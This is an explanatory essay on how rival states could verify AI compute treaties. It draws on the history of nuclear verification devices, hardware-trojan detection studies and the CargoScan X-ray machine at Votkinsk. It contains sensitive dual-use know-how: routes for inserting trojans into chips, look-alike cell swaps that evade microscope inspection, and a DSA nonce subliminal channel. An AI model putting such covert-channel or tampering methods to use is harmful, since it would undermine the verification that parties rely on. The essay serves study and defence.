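# Why rival states struggle to trust the same chip: the record of nuclear verification and its meaning for AI compute

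## What a host and an inspector each need from the same device

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other parties are keeping to an agreement. When the thing being checked is secret, such as the design of a nuclear warhead or an AI developer's code and data, the parties usually look for an instrument to do the checking, because human inspectors cannot forget what they have seen. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on such instruments since the late 1980s. Researchers studying AI treaties now face a similar problem with computers.

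Suppose that two states agree to cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and that each must let the other install a meter in its data centres. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a similar case, in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a threshold and let the other side monitor it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a treaty can state the threshold as a total number of operations (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second). Multiplying the speed by the running time gives the total. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed for thirty days, carry out about 10^25 operations.

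A satellite photograph would show the building that houses those chips, and a power reading would show that the chips were busy, but neither would show whether the 10^25 operations trained one new model or answered customers' questions for a month. Uranium is easier to check because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched it, whereas computations "do not leave physical traces", according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Power meters and bandwidth monitors inside the building would help somewhat, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says they cannot show what the chips are computing. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, still lists classification by power draw and bandwidth among the options. The longer paper behind it, *Mechanisms to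 Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describes physical limits on data flow between groups of chips as the most promising option. These limits would leave enough capacity to serve text to users but too little for a large distributed training run. The paper says many of the alternatives to recomputing a declared run would probably be hard to secure against a state trying to defeat them.

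So the meter has to sit close to the computation, which also puts it close to the secrets. Daley lists what a monitor could reveal while checking a threshold: how fast a state can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

### Two kinds of confidence

The host is the state or operator whose site, weapon or computers are under inspection. The inspector is the state or body that does the checking, which many nuclear papers call the "monitoring party". AI papers call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier, terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) took from computer security.

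Nuclear laboratories faced this problem in warhead inspections. A warhead emits gamma rays and neutrons, and a full record of them would help an expert work out its design. The proposed remedy is an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that takes in the secret measurement and releases only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a device that compares the secret quantity with a threshold negotiated by both parties and reports only whether the quantity is above it. A compute meter that worked the same way would report only whether the amount of compute used was below the cap.

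MacArthur and colleagues point out that such a barrier, by hiding the secrets from the inspector, also hides nearly everything the inspector could use to judge whether the green light is correct. Confidence therefore has to come from knowledge of the device itself, and the host and the inspector want to know different things about it.

Certification is the host's process for gaining confidence that the device is safe and leaks no secrets. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, lists tests for radio emissions, sound and stray signals on cables as part of this process. Tolk also notes a subtler leak. If a radiation detector stops as soon as it has enough data, an observer can tell from a short counting time that the source is strong. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified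 dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) adds that secrets can leak by accident, for instance when the device malfunctions.

Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the device works as agreed and reports accurate results. Brotz (2019), in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces this to whether the data are correct and complete. The inspector's main fear is what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that performance tests will not find because it lets the host make the device behave properly in every test and give altered results in actual use.

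The same two demands appear almost unchanged in AI proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records a data centre's traffic. The host must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in that traffic, and the inspector must not be able to extract the host's proprietary information through the device. A meter in a data centre also poses a problem that a single warhead measurement does not, because it reports repeatedly. Daley observes that a series of innocuous reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that the host must also consider what better analysis may later extract from stored data. Certifying the hardware does not prevent this, since the information leaks through the agreed output.

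### The last private access

On paper, the two processes hardly conflict. MacArthur and colleagues list fourteen principles for designing such equipment, including simplicity, modularity and complete documentation, and find that only two matter to the host alone and two to the inspector alone. Both sides also refuse "black boxes", parts supplied by the other side that they cannot fully understand. The conflict arises once the device is finished and someone has to take custody of it.

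If the inspector builds the compute meter, tests it at home and seals it, the host will not connect it to its servers on the inspector's word. The host's engineers will first want to open it in their own laboratory, without the inspector there to see what they look for and what they overlook. Suppose they find no transmitter and approve the meter. It has now spent some weeks with people who had the tools and the motive to swap a chip, so the inspector asks to examine it again, also in private. If the host agrees, it can no longer rely on its own approval, because the inspector could have added a transmitter during the second examination. Each private examination restores one party's confidence but removes the other's, so MacArthur and colleagues expect both to insist on having the last one.

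Tamper-indicating seals ease the problem by giving an absent party some evidence that nobody has opened the device. The inspector needs this evidence most while the device is on the host's premises, among the host's guards, but that is also where seals help least. MacArthur and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for an inspector to keep control of equipment there.

The problem gets worse once the device has measured something secret, because it may still hold traces of the secret and the host will not let it leave. Tolk therefore allows only trusted personnel unsupervised access after certification. As a result, an inspector who doubts a reading may be unable to take the device apart and look, although Kütt and Glaser think high confidence could require doing so. A compute meter would reach this stage as soon as it went into service, and then stay in place for months or years.

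MacArthur and colleagues propose random selection as the solution. The parties design the device together, the host certifies several identical copies, and the inspector then picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other to take home and dismantle. The host is the last to have private access to the copy used in the inspection, but it cannot know beforehand which copy that will be.

Choosing copies at random limits the host's chance of cheating undetected. Suppose there are ten copies of a device, the host has secretly altered *k* of them, and the inspector randomly picks one for use and another to test in its laboratory. The host succeeds if the copy in use is altered and the tested copy is clean, which happens with probability (*k*/10) × ((10 − *k*)/9). This chance is highest, at about 28 per cent, when the host alters five copies. If the inspector tests three copies instead of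 one, the host's best choice is to alter two, and its chance falls to about 13 per cent.

These figures depend on the laboratory recognising an altered copy when it examines one, which is a large assumption for a chip with a hidden function. As Tolk points out, random selection also cannot start after a sensitive measurement. The inspector must also guard its chosen copy from selection until inspection. MacArthur and colleagues themselves describe random selection as cumbersome and expensive when taken to extremes, and they say that its practicalities are poorly understood.

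The nuclear and AI papers also differ in how hostile they assume the parties to be. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both parties are committed to the agreement and want it to succeed. They add that the parties usually take turns as host and inspector, which discourages abuse, and that either can veto the design. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, assumes as the worst case that the government on either side is working with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced cyber-attack skills in the world. Such a party still wants to avoid being caught, so a moderate chance of detection may deter it, but it will also work much harder on the hidden switch.

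### Who builds the device

The party that makes the meter starts out with more confidence in it than the other party. According to *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), another Sandia publication, the other party must gain the same confidence before the meter is used.

If the inspector builds the device, the host fears a spying device inside its most sensitive building. This arrangement has nonetheless long worked in civil nuclear inspections. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, the inspector designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host then has a chance to certify it, according to MacArthur and colleagues. However, ordinary measurements of nuclear waste or spent fuel involve no sensitive information, so the host and the inspector can read the same instrument.

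In warhead verification, the host has tended to build the device, and the inspector has often had a very constrained opportunity to authenticate it, according to MacArthur and colleagues. The inspector then fears that the host has rigged it. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that a party that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can "design a machine that always gives you a green light".

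One compromise is for the host and inspector to build the device together, so that both know the design intimately and each keeps an identical reference copy. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues could point only to a partial demonstration of this. A joint team would still need to obtain chips. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which the parties purchase hardware and software anonymously, so that an adversary cannot know which items to alter, and buy enough processors at the start to last for the whole inspection regime. This suits common parts that thousands of other customers also buy, but hardly a chip made specially for a treaty, because its manufacturer knows what it is for.

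A neutral third party could supply the device instead, but the host and the inspector would each worry that the supplier secretly works for the other or that the other has penetrated it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so there are few candidates. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

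*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes splitting the equipment into modules, so that the party with the greater stake in a module can supply it while the other can still trust it. Several AI proposals go further by giving each side its own computer.

### Three levels of success

A claim that a verification device failed is unclear unless it specifies what the device failed to do. In the most basic sense, a device works if it gives the right answer in tests and displays nothing else. Kütt and Glaser list eight prototypes of information barriers, including systems from American laboratories, one from a British–Norwegian project and two of their own, so such devices can clearly be built.

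It is harder to build a device that experts on both sides accept. According to Kütt and Glaser, the host must not object to measurements on its classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the outcome. They write that these two conditions "have never been met simultaneously".

Finally, the device may be used under a treaty, but only if there is a treaty that calls for it. Kütt and Glaser wrote of warhead inspections as something that future agreements could require. A device may be missing from treaties because its critics were right, or because no government had occasion to adopt it. Adoption does not prove that all doubts were gone, because political actors decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate, as Daley stresses.

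The levels matter because a claim about the nuclear record has become an argument in AI policy, and versions of it differ in strength. Kütt and Glaser wrote that after almost thirty years of research on information barriers for warheads, "no viable and widely accepted system has emerged". Cankaya extends the claim to electronic systems for nuclear treaty verification in general, writing that researchers tried for three decades to make them mutually trusted and "failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal ASICs" (chips built for one particular task). According to a forum post that explains his proposal, *If you can't trust, then verify*, the United States and Russia failed through decades of arms-control talks to agree on a chip design that both could trust. That claim is about negotiations rather than laboratory research, so it needs different evidence.

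All three versions of the claim concern electronics of some complexity. In *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*, Brotz and Hymel (2016) report that specialists commonly hold that authentication gets harder as equipment gets more complex, which makes the processor look like the hardest part. Benz and Tolk single out programmable devices as particularly difficult. A processor that both sides had accepted would therefore refute the claim, but a seismometer or a neutron counter in treaty use would not by itself.

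Cankaya concludes from the record that the field should largely give up on making AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust, and should instead build systems that don't need them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more optimistic and argues that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes relies on narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether verification hardware could work between states. The estimates it collected ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible.

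## Can inspection show that a chip has no hidden function?

Two states could share a processor much more easily if each could examine the finished chip and confirm that it contains nothing beyond the agreed design. Their engineers would look for a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change that alters the chip's behaviour or leaks data. In a compute meter, the trojan could be the hidden switch that the inspector fears or the transmitter that the host fears. Engineers cannot remove a trojan from finished silicon the way they can patch faulty software.

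The US Department of Defense first publicly discussed the threat of hardware trojans in 2005, according to *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 detection study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, reports that a Syrian radar system failed to warn of an airstrike more than ten years ago, purportedly because of trojans in its electronics. The network considers the problem largely unresolved.

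### Who could alter the chip

Chip designers usually license finished blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies. Anyone with access to the supplier's files could add a function to a block, and every chip that uses the block would then contain that function. The buyer can simulate the block and, if the supplier provides the source code, read it. However, Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* reports little transparency about the security of licensed designs.

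Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tried a check of this kind on one block of an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. Their automated system, built on language models, listed what needed protection, described how an attacker might reach it and wrote the tests. In simulation, the block passed 30 of 31 requests on to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission, and the remaining request went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that every product with this block is vulnerable, because the surrounding circuits may do the checking. The tests found a missing safeguard because they were written to check for safeguards, which is easier than finding a function that the maker has hidden.

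Design software then turns the engineers' description of the circuit into logic gates and gives each one a position. HiPEAC notes that much of this software comes from outside companies that keep its source code closed. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) classifies the attacks that a corrupted design tool would make possible. It demonstrates three of them on an open-source toolset, one each against confidentiality, availability and integrity, and identifies gaps in the existing defences. A designer can use a second program to check that the gates still match the original description, but this works only if the second program has not been corrupted too.

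The designer can also search the gates for suspicious structures. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) tested machine-learning detectors by generating trojan-like patterns in designs of realistic size. The patterns did not change any function visible to a user, and the detectors missed them. Public test circuits are much smaller, so good results on them may not carry over to a real processor.

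The finished design goes to a chip factory, or foundry, as a layout file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. The foundry uses this file to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer onto silicon. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that an outsider who intercepts the file, or a single employee who can edit it, could swap a few parts of the circuit. Normal production would then build the change into the chips without anyone else's help. A digital signature on the file would expose a change made on the way to the foundry, but an insider could still edit the file after the foundry had checked the signature.

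A foundry whose managers take part in the plot can do far more. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of production. Semiconductor Engineering reports that foreign states can recruit insiders in friendly countries too, so moving production there does not solve the problem. An older idea, split manufacturing, divides a chip's layers between two foundries so that neither sees the whole circuit. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) warned that the basic version may not be secure enough and that its effectiveness is hard to evaluate. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, reports that Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to detect tampering during fabrication from production-line data, without destroying any chips.

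Finally, a packaging company encloses each chip and adds its external connections. Someone there could substitute a different chip or add a second one inside the package. An X-ray should reveal an extra chip, but detecting a well-made substitute would require closer examination.

The stage at which a trojan enters also determines how many chips carry it. A change to a licensed block, the layout file or a mask reaches every chip made from it, while a packaging worker can alter a single chip. Checks at different stages protect less when people at those stages collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for the severity of such combined attacks. A treaty partner would have to take these attacks seriously, since an intelligence service could recruit people at several companies.

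### What functional tests miss

A functional test feeds inputs to a chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Passing shows only that the chip behaves correctly for the inputs tried, and a trojan may respond to an input that nobody tries.

Suppose a trojan in a compute meter stays inactive until the meter receives one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A trillion tests with random numbers would find the trigger with a probability of about one in 18 million. If the trojan waits for two such numbers in succession, trying every pair would take about 1.8 × 10^19 times as long. A trojan that leaks data through the chip's power use or radio emissions might never produce a wrong output.

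Functional tests catch manufacturing faults and careless changes. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) finds that they give negligible assurance against sophisticated changes that preserve normal behaviour.

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a design never violates a stated rule, even on inputs that nobody has tried. The proof extends to the physical chip only if the chip matches the design, and checking that requires a microscope.

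### Comparing a chip with its design

Puschner and colleagues measured how well such a comparison works. They used chips from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), where smaller numbers mean smaller features. Team member Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Because they could not add trojans to the finished chips, Moos altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. This is equivalent for testing detection, because the chip and the file differ in a few places either way.

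The team compared standard cells, small ready-made circuits that perform simple logical operations. The red team made ten changes at random positions in each design. Four simulated replacing filler with a working cell, and six simulated swapping one type of cell for another. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 per cent of the 3.4 million cells on the four chips.

The "blue team" did not know what had been changed or where. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, destroying it, then photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined several thousand images, aligned them with the design file and extracted the image of each cell. To find added cells, the software searched the filler areas for vias, small metal connections that appear as bright dots. To find replacements, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type named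 in the design file.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It missed three replaced cells, all on the 28 nm chip, and raised 517 false alarms across the four chips. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms, and on the smallest chip a single speck could hide a whole row of cells.

The table below shows how many changes the team found on each chip, with false alarms in brackets. The last column gives the results of a 2026 method that Dorschel and colleagues applied to the same images.

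| Generation | Cells | Added cells, Puschner and colleagues | Replaced cells, Puschner and colleagues | Replaced cells, Dorschel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (136) | 6 of 6 (30) |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (6) | 6 of 6 (over 5,000) |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 (4) | 6 of 6 (11) | 6 of 6 (16) |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 (17) | 3 of 6 (343) | 6 of 6 (91) |

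People could check a few hundred false alarms by hand, but the size of AI chips is a bigger obstacle. The microscope took 23 to 53 hours per chip to photograph one to two square millimetres, while a single piece of silicon in a large AI processor covers about 800. At the speed of the 28 nm scan, which took 36 hours for 0.96 square millimetres, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years. Thirty microscopes would need about six weeks. Specialised microscopes may work faster, but leading AI chips have much finer features than any of the four test chips. A simple processor from the 1970s would take far less work to inspect.

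Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and algorithms would find the changes they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues investigated whether such changes are missed because the images are poor or because some cells look alike. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples into a clean map of its vias. They compared the maps of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that matched. For example, a pair in which 12 of 16 vias match scores 0.75.

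Five pairs of cells had a similarity score of 1 in the 28 nm generation, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. The average score was also higher at 28 nm, at 0.5 compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the older generations. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites, meaning one cell outputs 1 wherever the other outputs 0. If two cells have identical via patterns, no method based on vias can distinguish them, even with perfect images. Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a skilled human analyst would do better. They expect cells to be even harder to tell apart in newer generations, though they had only one 28 nm chip to judge from.

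The method found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment, but the red team had chosen its changes at random. A skilled attacker would replace a cell with one that looks identical. The paper's summary also reports fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, while its results show a reduction on only two. At 65 nm, the software mistook bright blemishes for vias thousands of times.

To show what an attacker could do with look-alike cells, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two or three of them in designs for a small processor, which disabled one of its basic protections. They did not manufacture the altered designs.

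The proposed remedy is to tell the design software to avoid all nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm. Doing so increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the nine types, but it could no longer pass for a cell that belongs in the design. A host and an inspector who designed a treaty chip together could adopt this rule from the start, but they could not apply it to AI chips already in data centres.

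Even then, the comparison could miss changes to the doping of the silicon, which earlier research has shown can alter a circuit without leaving an obvious trace in ordinary microscope images. It also assumes that the design file is free of tampering, so it cannot expose a trojan that came in through a licensed block or the design software.

### Combining partial checks

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) is an Oxford survey written with international AI agreements in mind. Its threat model covers chips from design through manufacturing and identifies the attack routes with the greatest impact. After evaluating the existing countermeasures, Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique provides enough protection.

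They recommend defence in depth, meaning several layers of checks, with stricter assurance for chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. In a monitored data centre, the processor that produces the treaty report would presumably need the strictest assurance. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. For example, inspecting the finished silicon can catch a change that an insider makes after the layout file's signature is checked. A second inspection adds little if it relies on the same corrupted design file as the first.

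Chip companies keep much of their production data secret, which makes outside checks difficult. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral third-party verification authorities and ways to share data confidentially. Such an authority would face the same doubts as a neutral supplier. The survey's stated aim is to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed". A hardware laboratory at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with which both Ilhan and Cankaya are affiliated, expects to release its first design profile for AI governance in late 2026.

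Layering can also save labour within a single inspection. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* proposes measuring the power signals of every device, sending the unusual ones for further tests and dismantling only a few, so that the most laborious work goes to the devices most likely to be altered. But very small trojans may pass the first screening. Dorschel and colleagues assume, without having tested it, that electrical methods would struggle to find the swaps they describe.

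### Dismantling a random sample

Microscope inspection destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of all devices carries a trojan and the inspector picks *n* of them at random. Each pick is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the stock is large, the picks are almost independent, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one altered device is therefore

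1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the devices are altered and the inspector dismantles 300, the chance of finding at least one altered device is about 95 per cent. That chance is nearly the same whether the stock holds 10,000 devices or a million. But if the host alters only one device in a thousand, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the inspector would have to dismantle about 3,000 devices to bring it back to 95 per cent.

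If the laboratory recognises an altered device only with probability *q*, then *p* in the formula becomes *pq*. Puschner and colleagues found half of the replaced cells on their 28 nm chip. If *q* is one half, the chance of detecting an alteration by inspecting 300 devices falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. The same chip also produced 360 false alarms. At that rate, 300 chips would produce about 108,000, and someone would have to decide whether each was caused by a speck of dust or a treaty violation.

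A fair draw also needs a complete list of devices, since the host could leave the altered ones off it. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the Taiwanese manufacturer almost certainly has such a list. Chips commonly carry a permanent number that identifies the production lot, the wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut) and the position on it. NIST (2026) reports that companies at a 2025 workshop, including AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, put traceability, the ability to follow a chip through the supply chain, at the top of their goals. Such records show where a chip came from but give no evidence about what the foundry put into it.

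*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum discussion, sketches how chips might be drawn at random for testing. The parties register every chip in a batch and shuffle them using a public source of random numbers. They can also register some deliberately altered chips, along with a sealed record identifying them. A laboratory that misses the altered chips is not good enough to clear the others. The discussion leaves unsolved how to prove which chip a half-destroyed sample came from and how to protect the host from an inspector who falsely claims to have found a trojan.

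Larger samples do not help when every copy contains the same trojan. If the trojan was introduced through a licensed block or a mask, *p* is 100 per cent, and the first chip the laboratory opens will contain it. A laboratory that cannot recognise the trojan in that chip will not recognise it in the three-hundredth using the same examination. Comparing the copies with one another will not reveal it either, because they all match.

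Sampling is also weak when the host needs only one altered device. If one device in 10,000 is altered, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. One may be enough if it combines the readings of all the others into the final report, and a host that decides where each device goes will put the altered one in that position.

The inspector can improve the odds by making a separate random draw for that position and dismantling every unit not chosen. If the host supplies 20 units, 19 go to the laboratory. If the host has altered two or more, the laboratory receives at least one of them, so the host's best plan is to alter exactly one and hope that the inspector picks it for use. The chance of this is 5 per cent, provided the laboratory would recognise an altered unit. The chosen unit must still be guarded on the host's premises. Cankaya proposes a system that still needs guards and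 inspectors to make sure that devices are correctly wired and installed, but does not require them to inspect the silicon in depth.

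## Devices that treaties accepted: seismometers, X-ray scanners and neutron counters

For decades, Washington and Moscow used monitoring equipment at each other's military sites without proving that the chips inside it had no hidden function. Instead, they limited what the equipment could measure, watched each other handle it and tested it on objects they already knew.

### Seismic stations and signed data

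A sensitive seismometer can record the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests in the late 1970s, they considered placing unattended seismic stations on one another's territory. Sandia National Laboratories worked on such stations. The inspector would supply the equipment, and the host would have a foreign sensor and transmitter on its soil for years.

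The inspector had to know that the host had not replaced the record of an explosion with a recording of quiet ground. The host wanted to read everything the seismic station sent, to check that it contained only ground motion data. Encryption would have protected the inspector's data but prevented the host from reading them. The station therefore had to send its data unencrypted, with some proof that nobody had changed them.

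One option is a secret key known only to the station and the inspector. The station uses the key and the data to calculate a short tag, and the host cannot calculate the right tag for altered data. But the host cannot check the tag either, so the tag might contain anything. The inspector could also invent a recording of an explosion, add a valid tag and accuse the host, and no third country could tell which of them was lying.

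A digital signature uses two keys. The station signs the data with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The host can therefore read the data and check the signature, but it cannot sign forged data without the private key. An inspector who keeps a copy of the private key can still invent a recording. To prevent that, each party can install its own signing unit, and they can agree to accept only data with both signatures.

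### Information hidden in a signature

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, discovered that a valid signature can carry a secret message. The discovery is relevant to seismic stations, but *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces it to a plan for counting missiles. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan required messages with signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

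In this plan, the United States was the host and wanted to keep the location of its missiles secret. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the signatures leaked those bits, the Soviet Union could learn which silos were worth attacking. Simmons called such a leak a subliminal channel, which is a kind of covert channel that passes information through a link or device not meant to carry it.

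The channel exists because many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has many valid signatures. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a later American standard, the signer picks a random number *k* and calculates two numbers, *r* and *s*, which together form the signature:

*r* = (*g*^*k* mod *p*) mod *q*

*s* = *k*^−1 (*H* + *x* *r*) mod *q*

Here *g*, *p* and *q* are public numbers, *x* is the private key and *H* is the hash of the message, a short fingerprint of its contents. "Mod" means the remainder after division. A rigged station could keep trying values of *k* until the last ten bits of *r* encoded a silo's number. This would take about 1,024 attempts on average, which is little work for a computer.

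A recipient who knows the private key can receive much more. Rearranging the second equation gives

*k* = *s*^−1 (*H* + *x* *r*) mod *q*

The station can therefore use a scrambled secret message as *k*, and a recipient who knows *x* can calculate it from the signature. An inspector who supplied the station might well know *x*. In the original version of DSA, *k* is up to 160 bits, or 20 bytes. A station that signed its data every ten seconds would produce 8,640 signatures a day and could secretly send about 173 kilobytes. The host would see correct seismic data with valid signatures and could not tell the scrambled messages from random numbers.

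A signature method that allows only one valid signature per message closes this channel, because the station has nothing to choose. Alternatively, the host can help generate the random number. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposed a practical system that provably has no hidden channel, and discussed treaty verification as one use. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the US National Security Agency thought that Simmons's method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. The blog also reports a reader's doubt about Simmons's account of the arms-control background, but this doubt does not extend to the mathematics, which anyone can check. The parties must agree on a safe signature method before they build the station, because tests of its output will not reveal the channel. AI proposals for cleaning a data centre's network traffic are also meant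 to close covert channels.

The test-ban talks of the 1970s ended without a treaty, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide monitoring network. As of October 2024, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it (Glaser 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*). It is still not in force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Most of the network operates anyway. The full network is planned to have 321 stations, of which 170 are seismic and the others detect sound waves or radioactive material.

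Host countries usually operate the stations themselves, to common specifications. The stations sign their data digitally, and a data centre in Vienna checks the signatures and shares the data with member states. Sensors can also report when someone opens a vault or an equipment housing. Since the data go to many governments, the host has little to hide in them. The remaining worry is that the host could feed a false signal into the equipment before the data are signed. Checking the signature would not reveal this, because it only detects changes made after signing.

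Large earthquakes help reveal when a seismic station is replaying old data. Seismologists can calculate when the waves should reach each station, so the replayed data will soon fail to match the other stations' records. Stations in neighbouring countries might also detect an explosion that the host wanted to hide.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), the SS-25 was essentially a variation of the SS-20. The missiles left the factory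 by rail in closed canisters, so the American inspectors at the gate could not see which type was inside.

The United States decided to X-ray the missiles. Its machine, CargoScan, measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, according to an official American history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The two governments set out the machine's specifications in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed on 21 December 1989. The American company Bechtel supplied the system, with an X-ray source from Varian and imaging equipment from American Science and Engineering. Other equipment at the gate included ordinary computers from IBM and Zenith. The technology also had civilian uses. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan,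 1995) describes a scanner at the port of Tacoma as CargoScan's direct descendant.

A full X-ray image would have revealed far more about the missile than its dimensions. The memorandum therefore restricted the image to the cylindrical part of the second stage, which was 307 centimetres long, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Within that length, the inspectors could see only strips along the top and bottom, because the image excluded a band extending 69.5 centimetres on either side of the missile's centre line. The strips showed where the curved ends of the motor casing began, which was enough to measure the stage. Each pixel represented about 7 millimetres.

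The Soviet side did not have to take the Americans' word that the machine kept to these limits:

- Soviet staff marked the railcar to show where the inspectors should switch the beam on and off. They also supplied the figures for setting the height of the detectors, and could shield the rest of the missile.
- They attached small radiation detectors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area. Both sides read these after each scan. Before each scan, they also picked two at random and exposed them to a known dose to make sure that they worked.
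- They could measure the beam with their own instruments, and the Americans had to notify them before switching it on.
- If the image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it from the machine's memory while the Soviet side watched, and then scan the railcar again.

The Americans had less reason to worry about tampering, because they owned and operated the X-ray machine. They calibrated it in front of the Soviet side before each scan, and an inspector and a Soviet escort signed the printed images. The inspectors could also ask the Soviet side to open a limited number of canisters. Before the machine was ready, the Los Angeles Times reported, inspectors could choose any eight a year. Opening a canister let them check the factory's declaration without relying on the machine.

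The machine was slow to enter service. According to FAS, Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents in June 1989, and later the equipment and operating procedures. That month the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" and that complex monitoring instruments had caused delays. Lifflander (2015), a former inspector at Votkinsk, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that American opponents of the treaty used the delay as an example of why peace was not verifiable.

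In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviets disagreed. FAS lists their objections about storing data on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander adds that they worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Soviets wanted to ensure that the machine photographed only as much of the missile as was needed to establish its dimensions.

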